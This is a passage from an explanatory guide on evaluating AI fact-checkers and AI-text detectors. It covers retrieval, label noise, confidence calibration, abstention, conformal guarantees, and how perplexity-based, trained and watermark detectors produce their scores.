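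They then repeated the test with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It judged 51 correctly with no evidence, 55 with the correct evidence, and only 24 with passages from a simple word-matching search. The model may have already known many of the answers, because the claims come from published fact-checks. It may also have answered "not enough evidence" when the search returned something irrelevant, which the test counts as an error but which would be a reasonable reply to an overseer. Letting the model search a second time when it was unsure raised its score from 24 to 30.

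So retrieval was the main problem here, but the search was weak. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) separated the stages more finely in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each model judged the claims under four conditions: with no evidence, with the deciding passage, with a long extract from the page containing that passage, and with short extracts from up to ten pages. The table gives macro-F1 for the two commercial models and the weakest of four small open ones.

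| Evidence | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama-3.1-Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Deciding passage | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Long extract from the right page | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The three models perform similarly when they are given the deciding passage. The small model falls behind when it has to find the passage itself, whereas the commercial models do slightly worse with a longer text and hardly any worse when they have to choose among pages. The researchers made sure that the deciding passage was among the extracts, so these results don't show whether a search would have found it.

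Poor retrieval can't explain all the errors, because no model scored above 0.78 in any version of the test, even when given the deciding passage. Some verdicts also seem hard to get right whatever the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that AVeriTeC's original baseline program almost never recognised conflicting evidence correctly, even when given the annotated evidence.

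Niwa and colleagues also found that all six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 got 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims right. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects the supplementary claims, which matter less to the reader.

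Huang and colleagues report the clearest 2026 result for a strong model with live search. Their checker runs several Google searches, reads whole documents and follows up on details. On their benchmark of research reports, it reached 87% accuracy with GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. With the older GPT-4.1 it reached 83%, while four earlier pipelines using the same model, including VeriScore and SAFE, scored 53% to 59%. Better searching and reading made a much larger difference than the better model. The checker was expensive, at about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, but checking claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 and still gave 76% accuracy.

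However, access to the web doesn't guarantee good evidence. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that large language models need curated context to fact-check political claims reliably, even when the models can reason and search.

### How far to trust the reference labels

All these accuracy figures assume that the labels are right. Huang and colleagues tested this by hiding 143 claims with known answers among the sentences their human experts were checking. They had made 120 of these claims by inserting errors into real sentences. The experts had PhD-level training and publications in the field, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and had to pass the hidden tests to receive full pay. They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so the experts must have missed many of the inserted errors.

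The experts then reviewed verdicts and explanations from AI checkers in three more rounds, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. This probably improved the benchmark's labels a lot. But two versions of the researchers' own checker, including the one with GPT-5, had proposed some of the corrections, so the checker's 87% score may be somewhat too high.

Wrong labels put a ceiling on measured accuracy. If there are two possible labels, a checker is right with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong independently of the checker's mistakes, then

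measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If annotators get 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect checker would appear to be 90% accurate, and one that is right 95% of the time would appear to be 86% accurate. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, its measured accuracy can instead be too high.

Huang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in older benchmarks by re-examining the items where their checker disagreed with the label. Correcting the wrong labels raised the checker's estimated accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%. This method can only raise the estimate, because nobody re-examined the items where the checker and the label agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of those. The true accuracy is probably between the two figures.

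Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how firm the labels are. Researchers usually report it as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people who audited VeriScore agreed on 78% of the claims, but chance alone would have produced about 56%, so their kappa was only 0.50. The experts behind *NewsBench* reached 0.39 on a similar measure. Agreement was much higher in *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, where automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims, with a kappa of 0.87.

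Some of the disagreement comes from the rules rather than carelessness. If an answer contains a true detail that the reference answer lacks, one benchmark could count the detail as an error while another accepts it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts such details if they are verifiably true. Niwa and colleagues had three annotators check each claim, and labeled it "supported" if one found supporting evidence and the other two found no evidence for or against it. That rule is sensible for a search task, but a majority vote would have given the opposite result.

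Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models examine 40 apparent errors by the systems they tested. Both models judged that 38% of these were labeling mistakes or debatable cases. This percentage is rough because the sample is small and the reviewers were language models. Usmanova and colleagues still recommend treating differences of less than about five points as possible label noise. SANCTUARY's drop on ClimateCheck is far larger than that. The four-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 in the research-report checker would fall within the margin if a similar one applies there.

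## Reading a confidence score as a probability

Benchmark accuracy describes a whole batch of verdicts, but an overseer reviewing a single verdict wants to know how likely that one is to be right. Many checkers show a confidence score beside each verdict. If a tool marks "Mary I died in London in 1559" as false with 95% confidence, the overseer may want to read that as a 1-in-20 chance of error. Whether that reading is sound depends on how the score was produced and whether anyone has compared such scores with how often the verdicts were right on similar material.

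### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every candidate token a probability. When the verdict is a single word, those probabilities supply a confidence score with almost no extra computation. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true", do the same for "false", and usually take the difference. A model that puts 88% on "false" and 8% on "true" gets 0.80. This score is the margin between the two options, so it doesn't mean the verdict has an 80% chance of being right.

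For longer answers, a program can average the probabilities of all the tokens, but an unusual phrase lowers the average just as a doubtful fact does. Many commercial services also hide token probabilities from their customers.

A user can get a confidence score from any chatbot by asking it for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. In a variant called P(True), a program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True". *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) includes P(True) among its measures.

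Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Free text makes the counting harder, because "She died in 1558" and "Mary's death came in November 1558" are different strings with compatible dates. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning first. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

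Suppose a chatbot is asked ten times what year Mary died and words each answer differently, giving 1558 seven times and 1559 three times. Grouped by year, the answers have an entropy of 0.88. If the program had treated every wording as a separate answer, the entropy would have been 3.32, the highest possible value for ten answers. An entropy of zero means that all the answers agree, but they may still be wrong, because a model that has learned the wrong year may repeat it ten times.

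Wang and colleagues test agreement differently, by asking a model for one explanation that assumes the claim is true and another that assumes it is false. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Canberra should come up in both explanations if the model has accurate information on the subject. The score is higher when the explanations contradict each other less.

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can also train a classifier on them. They run labelled true and false statements through the model, and the classifier learns which patterns go with each. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that recovered information about truth this way. Customers of commercial chatbots normally cannot access the activations.

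These methods can give very different numbers for the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks anyone who reports calibration to state which signal they tested, and an overseer should ask a vendor which signal it tested.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a checker has given 1,000 verdicts, and a careful person has since established which were right.

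| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

calibration error = Σ (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The weighted average gap here is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 6.5 points. All three gaps reflect overconfidence. An overseer who accepts every verdict scored 95% would expect 30 mistakes among the 600 but get 60.

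Real scores take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten, and the measured calibration error depends on how they choose the bins. Suppose 100 verdicts are scored 85% and 75 of them are right, while another 100 are scored 75% and 85 of them are right. The calibration error is 10 points if the two groups are in separate bins, but zero if they share one, because the average score and the share of correct verdicts are then both 80%.

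A score can also have a low calibration error and be useless for choosing which verdicts to recheck. The checker in the table was right 805 times out of 1,000. If it had given every verdict a confidence of 80.5%, its calibration error would have been zero. But an overseer with time to recheck 100 verdicts would have had to pick them at random, and would have found about 20 of the 195 errors. With the original scores, the overseer could recheck the 100 verdicts that had a confidence of 60% and find 45 errors. The AUROC is 0.70 for the original scores and 0.5 for the constant score.

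*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 1.3 points on trivia questions, but its AUROC was 0.495, which is no better than chance. Someone choosing a tool by calibration error alone might have picked this method.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between each verdict's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

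| Scores given to the same 1,000 verdicts | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 95%, 80%, 60% | 6.5 points | 0.70 | 0.147 |
| Constant: 80.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.157 |
| Corrected: 90%, 70%, 55% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.142 |

By this measure, the overconfident but informative scores do better than the perfectly calibrated constant. The Brier score also improves when a checker gets more verdicts right, so when two checkers differ in accuracy, it doesn't show which has the better confidence scores.

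### How well stated confidence matches results

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest recent test of models' stated confidence. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The six chat models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

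One new set, LifeEval, gives the sex of an American and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables provide the true probability. Changing the margin makes the task harder or easier without changing its subject.

| | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All question sets, all models | 88% | 79% |
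| LifeEval, within 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| LifeEval, within 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| LifeEval, reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| LifeEval, chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The models were overconfident on average, and much more so on the hardest questions, but they were underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less than accuracy does as a task gets harder.

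The reasoning models came close to calibration on LifeEval, though some may have memorised the life tables. An AI judge found strong signs of memorisation in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in the answers from the two Claude Sonnet models. The Sonnet models' calibration errors were only 4 and 6 points, so memorisation can't fully explain the reasoning models' good calibration.

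The question set closest to fact-checking gave much less consistent results. The researchers showed each model an answer, told it the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. About 52% of the answers were correct. GPT-o3's confidence averaged 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%, even though Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the well-calibrated models on LifeEval. An overseer can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one task will be well calibrated on another.

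Newer models also differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked still newer models to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right only 5% of the time.

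In fact-checking, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the claims and on whether the model can search. When Wang and colleagues had models judge claims from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 23.5 points on the biomedical claims in SciFact. Combining token probabilities with the agreement between explanations cut the error to 12.9 points, still large for anyone setting a threshold. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's confidence in medical verdicts didn't always match its accuracy, but that its more confident verdicts were more often right. Such a score can still help an overseer decide what to check first.

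*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) reports the best figure, a calibration error of about 1 point for GPT-5.4 with web search on 95 claims. But the model got 93 of the 95 right, so a checker that always stated 98% confidence would have done just as well on this measure. Two errors are too few to show whether low confidence identifies mistakes. The test does show that very high confidence can be justified when a strong model with search checks easy claims.

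### Correcting the scores with local data

An organisation can recalibrate a tool by labelling some of the verdicts it has received as right or wrong and measuring how often those with each score were right. For the 1,000 verdicts, the simplest correction is a lookup table that changes 95% to 90%, 80% to 70% and 60% to 55%.

Fitting a single number is safer when there is less data. In temperature scaling, that number is a divisor applied to the log-odds of every confidence score, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The results are then converted back to percentages. Dividing by 1.4 turns 95%, 80% and 60% into about 89%, 73% and 57%, and reduces the calibration error from 6.5 points to about 1.6. The verdicts stay in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.70, and neither correction makes the tool better at finding errors.

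The margin of error depends on the number of labels. With 55 right out of 100, it is about 10 points either way, so the tool's 60% could have been accurate. With 540 right out of 600, it is about 2.4 points, so the tool is clearly overconfident at 95%.

A correction fitted to one kind of material may not hold for another. Suppose the health charity recalibrates on first-aid leaflets and then starts printing leaflets about rare diseases, where verdicts scored 95% are right only 75% of the time. The lookup table will still turn 95% into 90%. A correction can even make scores less accurate because of the hard-easy effect, in which models are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Recalibrating on easy questions raises the scores, so applying the same correction to hard questions increases the overconfidence.

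### Letting the tool decline to answer

A checker can also abstain when its confidence is low. Coverage is then the share of claims that get a verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right.

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80.5% |
| 80% confidence or more | 90% | 83.3% |
| 95% confidence | 60% | 90% |

With a constant score of 80.5%, the only choices would be to accept everything or nothing.

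Overseers should check how a tool displays its abstentions. The program in *Trust but Verify* (2026) changes any verdict with a confidence below 0.6 to "not enough information". A reader could think the evidence is missing, when the program may have found evidence but reached a verdict with low confidence.

Models differ a lot in how often they give a definite verdict. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models on 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The smallest Llama 2 model gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of the claims, and its selective accuracy (the share of its definite verdicts that were correct) was around 60%. GPT-4o's selective accuracy was as high as 89%, but it sometimes gave a definite verdict on fewer than 40% of the claims.

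Letting a model abstain doesn't always make its other answers more accurate. In Yang's own system, GPT-5.4 could answer "uncertain", and did so for six of the 95 claims. It was right on 97.8% of the rest, while the ordinary search version was right on 97.9% of all 95. The six abstentions gave a human reviewer more work without making the remaining verdicts more reliable.

Abstention depends on confidence scores ranking right answers above wrong ones, and that ranking can fail when the questions get harder. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on medical questions. It answered 72% of US licensing exam questions correctly, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions, its accuracy was 15% and the AUROC was 0.51, so rejecting its least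 confident answers would have left accuracy about the same. None of the corrections the researchers tried raised the AUROC on these questions above 0.507. The paper describes the AUROC as calibration, but it measures discrimination.

Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among five sampled answers all failed on a subset of the specialist questions. The model was mostly guessing, so there was little knowledge for these signals to reflect. But the AUROC of stated confidence was still only 0.41 to 0.61 for five newer models, which answered between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions correctly.

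This matters for checkers that skip the search when they are confident, as EAVer does. Looking up documents improved Qwen's accuracy by 11 points on the specialist questions and by only 2 on the licensing exam. Confidence was therefore the least useful guide to when to search on the specialist questions, where searching helped most. EAVer's confidence rule did no harm on its own benchmark, but that result may not hold for specialist material.

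### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a stated limit on average. The scores don't have to be calibrated. For AI-written answers, the usual version deletes doubtful claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, and Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, study procedures of this kind:

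1. Collect past answers, split them into claims and label each claim as supported or unsupported.
2. Score every claim, for example by how closely it matches the retrieved passages.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any unsupported claim. A threshold just above that value would have removed all the unsupported claims from the answer.
4. Sort these values from lowest to highest. With *n* answers and an allowed error rate of α, take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
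5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above that value.

With 30 past answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 28th value. After filtering, a new answer is then guaranteed at least a 90% chance of containing no unsupported claims, provided it comes from the same source as the old ones.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because an answer that loses all its claims counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh filtered GPT-6 Luna's answers to 60 real search questions with a 95% target. Only 17% of the answers kept any claims, and 89% of those were fully supported, compared with 65% of the unfiltered answers. Counting the empty answers as successes raises the total to about 98%, but an editor who sees only the surviving text would find an unsupported claim in one answer out of nine. The filter did better on trivia questions, where 51% of the answers kept some claims and 96% of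 those were fully supported. GPT-6 Luna also labelled the claims, so the true figures may differ.

The condition about the source, called exchangeability, is that the new items could be shuffled in with the old ones without changing the statistics. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues deliberately broke this condition. They used a form of the method that returns a set of possible answers to a multiple-choice question and is meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Each of the 16 open models fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half.

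Their remedy gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. This improved coverage but made the answer sets somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of the new questions in advance, though not their answers, and it can't restore the full guarantee if the scores themselves behave differently on the new subject.

A guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models, changing only the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and the numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory. The answer sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use, but only 64% on average and 51% at worst when they differed. The lower figures come from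 a demanding combination of low temperature and low precision, and other combinations did little harm or made the sets too cautious. Still, a vendor could change these settings without telling the customer.

The most direct way to notice any of these failures is to keep labelling a small random sample of current verdicts. The sample must include high-confidence verdicts, because nobody would otherwise check them. If the top group was 90% accurate in past data but only 75 of 100 new verdicts from that group are right, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The organisation should then stop relying on the old threshold until it has recalibrated the tool on the new material.

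## How an AI-text detector produces its score

The editor's second tool labelled the paragraph on bumped heads "AI" without checking any of its claims. An AI-text detector works from the wording alone and normally has no record of how the text was written. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, some compare the text with patterns learned from examples, and others look for a hidden mark that the chatbot adds as it writes.

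### Measuring predictability

Predictability methods use a language model's next-word probabilities, as some confidence scores do. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a text begins with "President", and the model puts 37% on "Joe", 24% on "Biden" and 11% on "Donald". The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.99 for "Joe" and 2.21 for "Donald". Perplexity turns the average surprise into a single figure for the text:

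perplexity = exp(average surprise per word)

A perplexity of 8 means the text was as hard for the model to predict, on average, as if each token (a word or part of a word) had been one of eight equally likely options. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing.

A detector that relies on perplexity alone can mistake human text for AI text and AI text for human text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that perplexity fails on human documents that models saw in training, such as the Declaration of Independence. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together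 without the prompt, which the detector doesn't have.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. Its premise is that machine text sits near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Changes to human text can move the probability either way. The program works in three steps:

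1. A second model replaces short phrases, about 15% of the words, in each of roughly 100 copies.
2. The scoring model calculates the log-probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The program subtracts the copies' average from the original's value.

If the original text has a log-probability of −200 and the copies average −215, the drop is 15. The program divides the drop by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

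Scoring 100 copies is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), leaves the text as it is and compares each word with the alternatives that the model could have put in the same place. This made it about 340 times faster:

curvature = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability) ÷ standard deviation

The expected value and standard deviation describe the results the program would get if it redrew every word from the model's predictions. In the researchers' tests, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0.

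Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models:

score = average surprise at the actual words ÷ average surprise at the words the second model predicts

The first model measures the surprise in both cases. An odd subject raises both averages, so its effect largely cancels out. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written. DetectGPT had classified it as human-written.

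Suppose two texts, A and B, each have 20 words. At each position, the first model gives three possible words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second model gives the same words 55%, 35% and 10%. Text A uses the most likely word every time. Text B uses the most likely word 12 times, the second most likely six times and the least likely twice.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | 0.51 | 0.90 |
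| Perplexity | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Fast-DetectGPT curvature | 3.1 | 0 |
| Binoculars score | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Both newer methods would flag text A and pass text B. Text B scores exactly 0 on curvature because its words occur as often as the model's probabilities imply. Fast-DetectGPT therefore relies on chatbots choosing likely words more often than those probabilities imply.

The detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, so it usually scores the text with a substitute model, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect how much machine text it catches. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) set each detector's threshold so that only 0.1% of 3,000 human texts would exceed it. Binoculars then caught 41% of a set of machine texts, most of them deliberately altered, when it used its original pair of models, but less than 1% when it used a newer pair.

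### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns to distinguish human from machine writing using texts labelled as one or the other. The two sets of texts need to be carefully matched, or the classifier may learn differences in topic or genre instead of authorship. Pudasaini and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two different benchmarks relied on markedly different features of the writing, which suggests that this mistake is common.

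Emi and Spero describe how they trained an early version of Pangram, a commercial detector. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier and set aside 4 million for testing. For each human text in the first training set, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. The mirror of a restaurant review, for example, had the same star rating and named the same restaurant.

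Adding random examples eventually stopped helping because most texts were too easy to classify. The researchers therefore ran the trained classifier on the remaining human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They added these documents and new mirrors of them to the training set, retrained the classifier and repeated the process until it stopped improving. The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on the documents set aside. It also fell from 6.6% to zero on emails, which were not in the training set, so the classifier had not simply memorised the difficult texts.

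According to Epoch AI, a research group that compared three detectors in June 2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers.

General chatbots can now do the same job without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked them to list and quote the features that suggested a human or a machine had written it, then estimate the share that AI had produced. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

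A chatbot also gives reasons that an overseer can examine, though those reasons may not be what decided the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before the first chatbots as proof that a human wrote the text. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same request.

### Adding a watermark

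A watermark is a statistical pattern that the chatbot's operator adds to text as it is generated. In the best-known design, the generator is adjusted to choose tokens from a secret "green" set more often. A detector with access to the set counts the green tokens in a text and compares the total with the number expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is almost six standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

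A watermark gives much firmer grounds for a flag than a judgement about style, but text carries one only if the generator's developer has chosen to add it. Anthropic's Claude now adds one, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in August 2026. Many open models don't, and anyone can run those on their own hardware, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### What "40% AI" means

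If a score of "40% AI" beside a student's essay is a share of the text, as Turnitin's is, the program classified 40% of the prose as machine-written, which is a serious finding in a course that bans chatbots. If the score is instead the probability that a machine wrote the essay, a human author is more likely by the program's estimate. A teacher who confuses the two could accuse an innocent student or dismiss a well-founded flag.

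Other products define the percentage differently. AI News Audit's *AI Detection Metrics Explained* defines its article score as the probability that the article contains any AI-generated content, so a score of 40% doesn't measure how much of the article is AI-generated. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) divides each book into passages and calculates the percentage that Pangram labels as anything other than human-written. A book scores 40% whether AI wrote two fifths of its passages or only lightly edited them.

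Pangram's own score runs from 0 to 1. In the documentation for *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), 0.40 falls in the band for "lightly AI-assisted" text, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5. The next major version calculates the score for each segment of a text from two probabilities, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, a guide that quotes the maker's documentation:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

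A segment can score 0.40 because the program assigns a 40% chance to machine generation and 60% to human writing, or because it assigns an 80% chance to AI assistance and 20% to human writing. The first result leaves it unclear whether a machine or a person wrote the segment, while the second makes it fairly likely that a person wrote it with AI help. Neither the score nor the confidence level next to it (high, medium or low) is a calibrated probability.

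GPTZero has changed what its number means. *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists an older scheme in which GPTZero labeled a text scoring 40% to 88% as likely a mix of human and AI writing. The number is now the program's confidence in its label, so "Mixed, 90%" means 90% confidence that the text is a mix, not that AI wrote 90% of it.

A detector can also label a single-author text "Mixed" because the text is hard to classify. Epoch AI had chatbots write 297 passages in the style of particular authors, with no human contribution. Pangram labelled 12 of them "Mixed".

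### Edited and co-written text

In an OpenAI study cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change text that the user had supplied. *EditLens* distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. If a student writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, a detector can in principle assign each sentence to its author. If the chatbot paraphrases the student's paragraph, every sentence contains the student's ideas in the chatbot's words, so labelling each sentence as human or AI no longer makes sense.

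The right label then depends on what the overseer wants to know. Suppose a nurse writes a leaflet in Spanish and has a chatbot translate it into English. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), which deals with peer reviews, counts translated or polished text as human if a person wrote the core content. Desai and colleagues judge ideas and prose separately, so the leaflet has human ideas and AI prose. They count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a test set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Two detectors that follow different rules can therefore label the same document differently without either making a mistake, so an overseer needs a written rule about what help is allowed before choosing a detector.

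Since 2025, several detectors have been designed to estimate how much AI was involved in a text. Thai and colleagues took human texts from before 2022 and had language models edit them, using 303 different instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to substantial rewriting. They measured how far each edited version was from its original. One measure was the share of phrases in the edited version that had no close match in the original. They then trained a model called EditLens to predict that distance from the edited text alone, because an overseer seldom has the original.

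To check the distances, the researchers showed three people pairs of edited texts and asked which one AI had edited more. Their answers matched the measures moderately well. But the phrase measure ignores deletions, so an essay would still count as unedited if a chatbot cut half of it.

The cut-offs are also a choice. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats EditLens scores below 0.16 as human and those above 0.63 as AI-generated. Pangram, which uses the same technology with a rescaled score, sets its cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75. A score of 0.20 would count as edited on the paper's scale and human on Pangram's.

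A single grade can also hide different kinds of editing. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the share of words that AI changed from the average size of the changes:

overall editing = share of words changed × average size of change

The total is 0.20 both when a chatbot lightly adjusts 80% of the words, with an average change of 0.25, and when it heavily rewrites 25% of them, with an average change of 0.80. A teacher might allow the first as proofreading but want to discuss the second. The program scores each word separately, and it is better at finding the changed words (an AUROC of 0.885) than at judging the size of each change (a correlation of 0.38 with the true values).

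The older predictability methods are poorly suited to grading texts by how much AI was involved. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) sorted Korean texts into three such classes, and Binoculars had an average macro-F1 of 0.47, while plain word probability had 0.35.

### Whether detection can last

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that detection must get weaker as machine text becomes more like human text. Their argument uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. A detector's flags pick out a set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can't exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance, here called *d*. It follows that

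AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

If *d* is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can detect at most 21% of machine texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that a small difference becomes detectable with enough text. For example, if a chatbot picks the most likely word 62% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, the expected gap in 100 words is two words, well within the normal variation of about five. In 10,000 words, the expected gap is 200 words, roughly four times the normal variation of about 49.

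Both arguments are correct, because the distance between the sources grows with the length of the sample. The reply holds only if the sources differ to begin with and there is enough text from the same source. This could help a moderator who has hundreds of posts from one account, but it is little help to a teacher with a single short answer. The calculation also treats words as independent, which they aren't, so real texts may need to be longer than it suggests.

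Mitchell and colleagues found that detection still worked well on the largest public models of 2023. They suggested that a more capable model's writing need not be closer to human text, particularly if the model was trained on people's ratings of its answers as well as on human writing. Results from Desai and colleagues in November 2026 support this suggestion, because detectors still caught nearly all ordinary output from much stronger models. Machine writing gets closer to human writing when someone asks for a human style. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the 297 passages that chatbots wrote from a basic request. When the chatbots had five samples of an author's work to imitate, it missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of those in scientific writing.

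## How often detectors are wrong and what a flag is worth

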